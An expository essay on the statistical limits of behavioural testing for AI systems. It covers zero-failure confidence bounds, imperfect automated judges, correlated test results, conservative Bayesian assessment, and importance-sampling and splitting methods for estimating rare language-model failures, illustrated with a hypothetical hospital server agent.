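# Whether behavioural testing can cover everything an AI system may do in use

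## What behavioural verification is and what it would have to cover

Behavioural verification means checking whether a system meets a requirement by giving it chosen inputs and comparing its outputs and actions with that requirement. Engineers call the resulting evidence black-box because the tester does not need to know how the system works inside. White-box evidence also draws on the system's internal workings. Much of what developers and outside evaluators know about the safety of AI systems comes from black-box testing, but people then use those systems in situations that no tester tried. Software engineers have long asked how much tests establish about untested situations, and most of the concepts for answering that question come from their field.

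Unlike behavioural testing, formal proof does not require running the program. It starts from the program's text and a mathematical statement of what the program should do, and derives by logic that the program meets the statement for every input in some range. In interpretability research, the researcher looks at the numbers a trained network computes between input and output and tries to work out what they represent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, regard the thorough understanding that classical assurance demands as currently infeasible for machine learning, because training shapes behaviour by experiment on examples and leaves the inner workings opaque. They call existing proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative. If they are right, assurance of an AI system has to rely much more on evidence from its behaviour than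 assurance of an aircraft's control software does.

### The terms, with one agent as the example

Suppose a hospital lets an agent look after its servers. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. Staff send the agent tickets, and it reads logs and runs commands.

An *input* is everything that reaches the model before it acts: the ticket, the earlier conversation, the log files it has opened, and the results of its own commands. The ticket "The X-ray viewer is slow" is therefore part of a different input on a quiet morning than when the disk is nearly full, because the logs and command results differ.

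A *deployment domain* is a kind of use with its own users, tasks, tools and surroundings. Server maintenance at this hospital is one domain, and drafting letters to patients would be another, even if the same model did both.

The *operational profile* is the probability of each kind of input or situation in real use. For example, 90% of the tickets an agent receives might be requests for a password reset, and 0.1% might be requests to move a database.

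*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) defines *failure* relative to a specification, which is a set of allowed pairs of input and output. A program fails on an input if the specification covers that input and the program does not produce an allowed output for it. The program's failure set is all the inputs on which it fails. For example, the agent fails when it resets the wrong doctor's password.

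Behavioural testing needs an *oracle*, a procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a failure. For password resets, a short script can check which account changed. For "tidy up this folder", a person or a second model has to judge the result. Zhao (2026) stresses in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a failure is separate from the verdict on it, so an oracle can miss real failures and reject acceptable work.

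A *catastrophic failure* is one whose damage cannot be repaired. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a narrower definition from aviation, a condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The hospital's agent fails catastrophically if it deletes the patient records and every backup. The wrong password is not a catastrophic failure, because somebody can fix it with a phone call.

Profile and oracle combine into one number, the *failure probability*: the chance that one use, drawn from the operational profile, ends in the stated kind of failure. In Zhao's simplified setting, where the system always responds to an input $x$ in the same way and the oracle makes no mistakes, it is

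$$p = \sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability of $x$ under the profile and $F(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. For a model that picks its words partly at random, $F(x)$ becomes the chance of failing on $x$.

In an invented example, the agent fails on 1 password reset in 10,000, on 1 in 1,000 of the other routine tickets (9.9% of the total), and on 1 database move in 20. These contribute 0.00009, 0.000099 and 0.00005 to the sum, so $p$ is about 0.00024, or one ticket in 4,200. Database moves make up a thousandth of the tickets but a fifth of the failures. The irreparable failures would probably happen there too, and a tester who tried 500 typical tickets would most likely not see a single database move.

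### How many inputs there are

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^5$ choices at each position, so there are $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, roughly the length of one sentence. A machine that ran a billion tests a second for ten billion years would test about $3 \times 10^{26}$ of them.

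Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that no member of staff would type, but the rest are still too many to test. If only ten tokens make sense at each of the 20 positions, $10^{20}$ prompts remain, and testing them at a million a second would take about three million years. Real inputs are also much longer than 20 tokens. The hospital's agent reads log files thousands of tokens long, along with the results of its tools, any memory it keeps between sessions and the conversation so far, and each of these multiplies the number of possible inputs.

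The numbers would matter less if similar inputs reliably led to similar behaviour. An engineer who tests a bridge with a load of forty tonnes learns something about how it will carry thirty. But Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, point out that digital systems behave discretely, so failure-free operation in one context usually gives no basis for a claim about another, similar context. Language models can also respond differently to similar inputs. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an old and small model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. The gap may not be as large in current models, but the experiment shows that testing one wording of a request cannot simply replace testing the others.

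Figures for *coverage*, the share of a stated set that testing has exercised, can therefore mislead. A tester can truthfully report 100% coverage of the kinds of ticket the hospital receives after trying almost none of the possible inputs of each kind.

The same difficulty arises for machines far simpler than a language model. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible pairs, and he estimated that trying them all, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication, would take more than 10,000 years. The multiplier will therefore perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its owners still need every one to be right because they do not know in advance which few they will ask for. Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate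 a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope was to use its internal structure.

### Three claims that a clean test report may suggest

If the agent has handled 5,000 test tickets and the oracle has flagged nothing, a reader of the report might conclude that no failure occurred in the tests, that failures will be rare at the hospital, or that the agent cannot fail.

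To support the statement that no failure occurred, the tester needs the records and a trustworthy oracle. Although the statement is about the past, it can still be wrong if the oracle missed a failure.

The claim that failures are rare is a prediction, and it must specify a usage profile. To support it, the tester must draw test cases at random from that profile (or correct for the difference), keep the version of the system fixed, use an oracle whose errors are known to be small, and run enough tests to support a statistical bound. The next section covers that calculation. Probability is needed even for a conventional program that does the same thing every time on the same input because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, the uncertainty lies in the use. Developers would fix the failures they knew about, but nobody knows which inputs will arrive or which of the untried ones would fail.

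The claim that the agent cannot fail covers every input, so one counterexample refutes it, but no sample of inputs can prove it. Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* in August 1969 that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..." He argued that programs have too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate correctness, and inferred that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program text.

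The remark implies that testing cannot show that failure is impossible, but 5,000 well-chosen tickets are still good evidence, up to a point, that failure is rare. Proof has limits too. It shows only that a program meets its specification, and no one has a mathematical specification of "do nothing that harms patient care". Engineers can sometimes prove that a program is free of one class of fault, but Littlewood and Strigini observed that how much this should increase confidence in the whole program was still a matter of informal expert judgement.

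### Looking for faults and estimating reliability

The choice of tickets depends on the purpose of the test. Frankl and colleagues distinguish debug testing, in which testers look for failures so that developers can remove the causes, from operational testing, in which testers give the software the distribution of inputs they expect in use and wait for failures to occur. At the hospital, a tester looking for faults would send the agent ambiguous requests to move databases when the disk is almost full, while a tester estimating reliability would send mostly password resets because they will make up most of the agent's work.

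Neither result converts directly into the other. If the fault-finder breaks the agent in 30 of 100 attempts, the hospital should not expect 30% of its tickets to go wrong. If none of the attempts breaks the agent, that is encouraging, but the tester cannot derive a failure probability from it without relating those attempts to the profile. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is fault-finding, and Zhao places benchmarks built from difficult tasks nearer to fault-finding than to reliability assessment.

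Finding and removing more faults may do little to make software more reliable. The best evidence for this comes from Ed Adams, who studied nine large software products at IBM and published the results in 1984. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years, on average. Zhao illustrates the effect by calculating that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, reports that only around 2% of the faults in Adams's data caused most of the observed failures. A falling fault count therefore need not mean a falling failure rate. Hatton also cites evidence that one correction in seven is itself faulty. On that figure, repairing the hundred 5,000-year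 faults would introduce about fourteen new faults of unknown frequency, while preventing only 0.02 failures a year.

Counting faults is also difficult because nobody can say exactly what one fault is. Frankl and colleagues note that programmers identify a fault by the change that removed it, and that two teams debugging the same program may make different changes and so list different faults. Instead of faults, Frankl and colleagues use regions of the input space where a given change removes the failures. Faults are even harder to define in neural networks, which usually have no faulty line to rewrite. Developers retrain the model, and that can alter its behaviour on inputs far from the ones that caused the failures.

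The 5,000-year faults in Adams can still do harm. If 5,000 years is the interval for one installation, ten thousand installations running together will meet a given fault about every six months. Frankl and colleagues state that they weigh a fault only by how often it causes failure, and leave out the consequences. That simplification is sensible for most software, but in a system that can fail catastrophically, the rare fault may be the one that matters, and operational testing is poor at finding it. A developer of such a system has reason to do both kinds of testing and to keep the results separate.

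### When testing everything is possible

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception to Dijkstra's remark. A tester can prove a function with finitely many inputs correct by trying them all, which is practical for small programs. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated set-up that tested a control algorithm then in service, running 320 cases per second on each processor core. Ashmore suggested that a 32-core machine could exhaustively test, within 24 hours, a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three on/off flags. Such a program has $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, input combinations, which would take under four hours to test at that rate.

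Ashmore also describes what he calls "partial exhaustive" testing. Some monitoring software only triggers a safe shutdown under certain conditions. If only a few million inputs meet those conditions, the tester can try them all and find out whether the software ever fails to trigger a shutdown when it should. These tests don't cover whether it also triggers shutdowns without cause.

The oracle took up most of the time in Ashmore's set-up. The program alone ran about a million cases per second per core. At that speed, Dijkstra's $2^{54}$ multiplications would take a 32-core machine about eighteen years, or a thousand such machines about a week, so hardware is now fast enough to test the multiplier exhaustively. It will not become fast enough to test every prompt, because a machine a thousand times faster runs only a thousand times more tests, while one extra token multiplies the number of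 prompts by 100,000. A language model's inputs are also finite, since it can read only so much at once, but with a limit of 100,000 tokens there are about $10^{500{,}000}$ inputs of full length.

Besides the time to run every case, exhaustive testing needs an oracle that can judge each one, and nobody has written down the right response to every request a general-purpose system might receive. Each test must also start from the same state. For programs with memory, Frankl and colleagues treat the whole sequence of inputs since a reset as a single test. Testing the hospital's agent this way would mean covering every possible history of tickets since it was switched on. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so the model can pass on an input once and fail on the same input the next time. Passing every test once would therefore not rule out failure.

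## What a run of tests without failure proves

Suppose the hospital's agent has handled 5,000 test tickets, drawn at random from the operational profile, and a perfect oracle has flagged none of them. The agent's failure probability $p$ is very unlikely to be 1 in 100, because an agent that bad would almost certainly have failed at least once. But $p$ could easily be 1 in 4,200, the figure from the invented example above, since such an agent would handle all 5,000 tickets without a failure about 30% of the time. Statisticians set an upper limit on $p$ by working out how large it could be before a run without failures would be surprising.

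### Three over n

If every test fails with probability $p$, and the result of one test does not change the chances of the next, then the chance of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The tester chooses a chance small enough to count as a surprise, usually 5%, and solves for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$, rounded. For 5,000 tickets without a failure, the limit is 0.0006, or about one failure in 1,700 tickets. The result still holds if some tickets are riskier than others, as long as the tester draws each one at random from the profile, because $p$ is the average failure probability across the profile.

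This is usually called a 95% upper confidence limit. In the classical sense, which Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, it means that software whose failure probability is worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It does not mean that $p$ lies below the limit with 95% probability, though the name is easily misread that way. To get a probability for this particular agent, the assessor also needs to state what it was reasonable to believe about $p$ before the tests.

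A tester can also use the formula to calculate how many tests are needed. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, did this for software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. To show with 95% confidence that the software lets through fewer than 5%, 0.5% or 0.2% of under-age customers, they needed about 60, 600 or 1,500 under-age test subjects. Higher confidence requires more tests. At 99%, the 3 in $3/n$ becomes 4.6, so Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, asks for 4,600 tests without failure to support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 to support 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises the 95% limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

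The table shows the limits multiplied by the amount of use, assuming a service that answers a billion requests a week.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on $p$ | Expected failures a week at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 0.000003 | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.000000001 | 1 |

The last column gives the highest number of failures consistent with the test results. The true number may be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard exact method returns a lower limit of zero when no harmful output turns up. The table also shows that to limit the expected failures to one in a given period, the tester has to run three times as many tests as the service will handle requests in that period.

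AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse, has 520 prompts. A run with no failures limits the harm rate on prompts of that kind to about 0.57%, at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) asks how far such a result should move someone deciding whether a model has a given harm rate or half that rate. For a common harm, with possible rates of 1% and 0.5%, the result is good evidence for the lower rate and shifts the odds towards it by a factor of nearly 14. For a rarer harm, with possible rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the result is close to worthless. It shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, so someone who began at fifty-fifty would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

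### A million years of testing

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and wanted to know whether statistical testing could ever confirm such a figure. If the software fails at a constant rate, the average time to a failure has to be

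$$\mu = \frac{10}{-\ln(1-10^{-9})} \approx 10^{10}\ \text{hours}$$

A tester who ran one copy day and night would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. Ten copies would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight system.

Even these times are too short for a sound conclusion. Each is only the time in which a system that just meets the target would be expected to fail once, and Butler and Finelli warn that a test ending at the first failure has very large errors, both of accepting bad systems and of rejecting good ones. By the rule above, 95% confidence requires $3 \times 10^{10}$ hours without failure, which is about 340 years on 10,000 copies.

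The history of debugging might shorten the time needed for testing. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the failure rate as it falls from one repair to the next, then extrapolates the curve to the latest version, so testers don't have to test that version from scratch.

In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. On a line fitted to the results, each repair divided the probability by about four. Flight software that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per flight becomes $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. The fitted line reaches that target after 23 repairs. But programmers can repair a fault only after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd fault would cause one on about one input in $10^{14}$. At ten tests a second,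 finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The growth model saves time, but far too little, because the last faults to be repaired are almost as rare as the failures the target allows. The calculation also assumes that a line fitted to six points still holds at failure rates nearly 300 billion times lower than the last one measured.

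Littlewood objects that, even for modest targets, the curve describes only earlier repairs and doesn't show whether the latest one introduced a new fault. There is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. His cautious advice is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the clean tests since the last change. This advice fits AI models particularly well because developers repair them by retraining. If a team finds one failure in a million tests and retrains the model, it has, strictly speaking, no clean tests of the model it plans to release.

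### How much of this carries over to AI

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely, because the expected test time depends on how many inputs the system handles in use and how quickly the tester can run each one. With a tenth of a second per test, and the same target of $10^{-9}$ for ten hours, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 32 years for one input an hour, and 16 days for one input a month. They did not expect this to help much with real-time control, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

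Many AI systems fit the exception better than a flight computer does. A language model waits for a request, so testers can send the next one as soon as it has answered the last. Copies are cheap compared with flight hardware. If a test takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies running side by side can finish three billion tests in 35 days. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an evaluation size of one million on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Where a model made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million. Using 5.3 instead of 3 corresponds to counting a 0.5% chance as the surprise. Kaur's calculations assume that at most 100,000 independent trials are feasible, which looks too low for short questions with answers that a program can check.

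Agents take longer to test. If each test is an hour of work on a simulated hospital network, three billion tests take 34 years, even with 10,000 copies running in parallel. The number of tests needed also grows with use. If a service handles a billion requests a week and may cause at most one expected failure in ten years, it needs about 1.6 trillion tests without a failure. Testers can learn more from each test by looking for likely failures or extrapolating from milder ones, but both methods need further assumptions.

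Somebody also has to check the answers, as Butler and Finelli mention, and that work grows quickly here. A person who spent one minute on each of three billion transcripts would need 25,000 working years. In practice another program has to do nearly all the judging. Testing with a very large $n$ therefore depends on test generators and automatic judges whose errors do not shrink as $n$ grows.

### Tests that repeat one another

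A generator that writes 1,000 kinds of request and fills each with 1,000 different names and dates produces a million prompts. If the model passes or fails all the prompts of one kind together, the tester has run only 1,000 independent tests, and the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%, a thousand times higher than it would be for a million independent tests.

Running the same prompt again is different from running a near-copy, because most models choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models failed on some repetitions of a fixed prompt with fixed settings, and that three or fewer runs could miss those failures. Testers therefore need to repeat a prompt before concluding that it is safe. To estimate the average failure rate over the whole profile, one run on each of many fresh prompts is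 enough, and repeating prompts is less efficient. A few repetitions are also unlikely to find very rare failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe output with probability $10^{-6}$, which ten responses per prompt would almost never reveal. It also notes that a model's responses are not always independent.

Failures can come in bursts for other reasons. An agent may write a false note to its memory and then get every later ticket wrong. Salako and Zhao describe this with a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz, which adds one number to $p$: the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. The chance of $n$ clean tests becomes

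$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

With $\lambda = p$, the tests are independent and the expression reduces to $(1-p)^n$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, failures come in bursts of 100 on average, and a million clean tests give about as much evidence as 10,000 independent ones. With $\lambda = 1$, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 then passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so clean results after the first add no evidence.

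### An oracle that misses half of all failures

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, study the case where one language model judges the outputs of another. If the judge flags a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable outputs, the rate of flags is

$$p_{\text{flag}} = f + (s-f)\,p$$

A judge that never raises a false alarm but misses half of all failures has $f=0$ and $s=0.5$. A million tests without a flag limit the rate of *flags* to 3 in a million. Since only half the failures produce a flag, the limit on real failures is 6 in a million. The service with a billion requests a week could therefore have 6,000 failures a week, rather than the 3,000 allowed in the table above. In general, the limit is $3/(sn)$. If this were the only problem, running twice as many tests would bring the limit back to 3 in a million.

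The calculation is this simple only if the judge misses failures at random. Suppose that half of the agent's failures are wrong commands, which the judge always catches, and the other half are patients' names copied into a log that the judge never reads. The judge still misses half of all failures, but a clean run now limits the rate of wrong commands to $3/n$ and puts no limit on the rate of leaks. The tester could infer one rate from the other only by assuming that the two kinds of failure will stay equally common, and the next round of training may well remove the wrong commands but not the leaks.

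The tester also has to estimate $s$. Feng and colleagues have people label a small set of outputs, compare the judge with those labels, and account for the uncertainty of that comparison in the test. In their main illustration, people label 100 outputs, the judge labels 10,000, and the test is whether the failure rate is below 25%. At rates near 25%, the labelled set contains plenty of failures. Even if it contained 20 and the judge caught ten, the true $s$ could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, and at the low end the limit becomes $11/n$. At a failure rate of a few in a million, 100 labelled outputs will almost certainly contain no failures, so the tester can't use them to estimate $s$. Planting artificial failures helps if they resemble the real ones.

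A judge can also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable outputs, a million tests will produce about 1,000 flags, perhaps with one or two real failures among them. People can review the flags and remove the mistakes, but this won't find failures the judge missed.

### Inputs left out of the tests

After $n$ clean tests that leave out a share $w$ of real use, the failure probability can still be as high as about $3/n + w$. If the tester skips the hospital's database moves, which make up a thousandth of all tickets, this upper limit stays above 1 in 1,000 even after a billion clean tests.

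Littlewood reports that engineers ran a very large statistical test on the software that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, but that the test cases were not statistically representative of the demands the software would meet. The assessors therefore could not derive a failure probability directly from the results. They combined the results with evidence from design and code analysis, and agreed that this supported a figure of 1 in 1,000 but not the original target of 1 in 10,000. A new review of the plant's wider safety case showed that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

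### The least confidence that the evidence supports

To calculate the probability that $p$ lies below some limit, an assessor has to start with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible values of $p$ before testing. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of values that made the test results likely and lower the rest. The result depends on the prior. An assessor who starts by treating every value of $p$ as equally likely will give a system that has passed all $n$ tests only about an even chance of passing the next $n$. Littlewood cites a similar result for hours of operation.

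Few assessors could defend an exact probability for every possible value of $p$. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks them for a few beliefs that they can defend, considers every prior compatible with those beliefs, and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use an assessor who is 75% confident before testing that $p$ is at most $10^{-5}$, and who needs to know whether it is below $10^{-4}$. The worst compatible prior puts the 75% exactly at $10^{-5}$, the least favourable of the good values, and the other 25% only just above $10^{-4}$, where a bad system is hardest to expose. If the tests are independent, the confidence after $n$ clean ones is

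$$\frac{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n}{0.75\,(1-10^{-5})^n + 0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n}$$

and it climbs towards certainty.

If the assessor allows a 5% chance that results are positively correlated, the worst prior assigns that 5% to a bad system with $\lambda = 1$, which passes every test if it passes the first. In the denominator, $0.25\,(1-10^{-4})^n$ becomes $0.20\,(1-10^{-4})^n + 0.05\,(1-10^{-4})$, and the last term does not shrink as $n$ grows.

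| Clean tests | Least confidence, tests independent | Least confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% |

The last column falls despite the extra good results because even a system with $p = 10^{-5}$ should have failed about five times in 500,000 independent tests. A perfect record is therefore unlikely from the good system the assessor had in mind, whereas the bad system with perfectly correlated results would have produced one almost every time. Salako and Zhao suggest that such a record could arise simply because the inputs were too easy or the oracle was missing failures.

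The fall in confidence depends on the prior being as pessimistic as the stated beliefs permit. An assessor who can justify more beliefs may avoid it. For example, if the assessor is 70% confident that the software has no faults, with the same 5% doubt about correlation, confidence keeps rising with clean tests and levels off at about 93%. That initial 70% confidence can be reasonable for a simple reactor protection system. Salako and Zhao do not think it reasonable for self-driving cars, because the cars rely on imperfect machine learning. It would be at least as hard to defend for a general-purpose language model.

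When the required confidence is high, even a very small doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion they support. In one calculation, a system that cannot be faultless passes 100,000 tests. If the results are independent, the 99% upper limit on its failure probability is $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Allowing a 0.35% prior probability that the results are positively correlated raises that limit to 0.1, more than two thousand times as high.

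A few isolated failures among many passes can help, because they rule out perfect correlation and show that the oracle detects at least some failures. The least confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although this takes many more tests. If the record has no failures, Salako and Zhao advise assessors to look for other evidence against the pessimistic explanations before testing further. For the hospital's agent, that could mean adding known failures to the transcripts to see whether the judge catches them, and comparing the test tickets with a sample of real ones.

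## Estimating failures rarer than any seen in testing

The 3/n limit uses only the fact that none of the tests failed. To get below it without running more tests, a tester has to add information, such as a belief about where the failures lie or a measure of how close each test came to failing. Several methods do this, and some give figures thousands of times lower than 3/n. How much to trust those figures depends on the added information.

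### Testing the suspicious cases more often

A tester who uses *importance sampling* draws risky cases more often than they occur in use, then gives each of them less weight in the result. If $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the operational profile and $Q(x)$ is the probability with which the tester draws it, the estimate after $n$ tests is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,F(x_i)$$

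where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, as before. A failure on an input that the tester draws 500 times too often counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose the hospital's agent deletes the patient records and every backup in one out of every 1,000 database moves, and never on any other ticket. Database moves make up one in 1,000 tickets, so the chance of a deletion is one in a million per ticket. A tester who runs 20,000 ordinary tickets on a simulated copy of the network will see about 20 database moves and has a 2% chance of seeing a deletion.

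Now the tester draws half of the 20,000 tickets from database moves alone and the other half from the ordinary profile. Each database move gets a weight of 0.001/0.5005, or about 0.002. Around ten of the 10,000 moves end in a deletion, so the estimated deletion rate is $10 \times 0.002 / 20{,}000$, which is one in a million. With ten failures, the plausible range is roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in a million. Ordinary testing would need ten million tickets to find as many deletions.

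The tester was right to suspect database moves, but might have missed another source of failures. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 asks the agent to free up disk space, and in a tenth of those cases the agent deletes everything. These tickets add ten in a million to the failure probability, so the true figure is eleven in a million. If all 20,000 tests are database moves, the estimate stays at about one in a million, however many more database moves the tester runs.

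Keeping half of the tests ordinary is of limited help. The 10,000 ordinary tickets have about a 10% chance of including one of the new deletions. If one turns up, it gets a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, which is nine times too high. Otherwise the estimate is eleven times too low. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a tester normally runs only one, and the ten observed deletions make the low estimate look precise. If no new deletion turns up, the ordinary tickets only put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on failures outside database moves, which is 300 times the estimate.

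No other choice of $Q$ would remove the problem. The probabilities in $P$ and $Q$ both add up to 1, so a tester who draws some inputs more often than users send them must draw others less often. If all the failures lie among the neglected inputs, a clean run supports a weaker limit than 3/n. Importance sampling therefore depends on the tester being right about where failures are, or at least where they are not. The weights also have to be right. If database moves turn out to be 0.5% of tickets, the estimated risk from them is five times too low.

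### Searching for the edge of safe behaviour

DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes a way to choose the suspicious cases for robots, drones and vehicles in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Its example is a car that follows another safely at most distances and speeds but will crash if the car in front brakes suddenly when they are near the edge of the safe range.

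The tester begins with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untried cases and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The tester uses it to choose further tests near the suspected boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, then updates it with the results. The tester then draws a share α of the cases from the region that looks dangerous and the rest from normal operation. Raising α finds more failures but gives less protection if the Gaussian process is wrong. Finally, the tester reweights the results and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

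DNV's researchers tried the procedure on simulated cruise control and on a quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. In both cases it gave less variable estimates and tighter limits than ordinary sampling. The quadrotor was harder to test because its state has more dimensions, which makes it riskier to rely on an imperfect map of the dangerous region. DNV says the limit holds only if the simulator is realistic and the picture of normal operation is correct.

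A Gaussian process can map distance and speed because they are numbers. A ticket written in English has no such coordinates, so researchers who work on language models have had to use other methods to find the dangerous cases.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A language model's failure may be rare because few inputs trigger it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this in very small models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random tokens and estimated how often a chosen token would be ranked the most likely next one. They found the true probabilities, which lay between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running each model 4.3 billion times on each input distribution. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs.

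Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that favour the chosen token, did better than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating its tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling. But the search can fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

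Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark and found that the search methods often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a new system. Parulekar and Liu instead adapted *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one case in ten reaches the first level of danger, and one in ten of the cases at each level reaches the next, the probability of reaching the ninth level is $10^{-9}$. The method keeps the cases that reach each level and makes varied copies of them to find cases that reach the next.

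Parulekar and Liu's version of splitting varies the model's activations instead of its input text, so it needs an assumption about which activations real inputs produce. When the assumed distribution had the wrong tail, some estimates were far too low. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the older activation method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older method did better because it tended to overestimate. The second comparison seems more relevant to catastrophic failures.

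Failures can also be rare because the model gives a bad answer to the same input only occasionally. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next word. When it chose words at random according to their probabilities and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

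To avoid so much sampling, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations. They drew answers from the unsafe version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. Their results generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The same method showed that the estimated risk for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to the risk for another. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was $5 \times 10^{-12}$. One of 25 ordinary rewordings raised it to 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. Ten thousand ordinary answers cannot confirm an estimate as small as the first. An unsafe version of the model could also receive such a low estimate if it rarely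 produced the harmful answers the original model would be most likely to give.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why the samples may not reveal such an error. They train the unsafe version by changing the model's parameters, which can make easily found failures more likely and others less likely. An answer containing one of the less likely failures would receive an enormous weight and expose the problem, but such answers almost never appear in the sample, so the observed weights look stable.

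The experiments used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, and covered more than 300 events whose probabilities could be estimated independently. For one family of events, with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. After training, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2's rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. Ordinary sampling would usually produce no such event in 128 attempts, which would only put an upper limit of about 2% on its probability.

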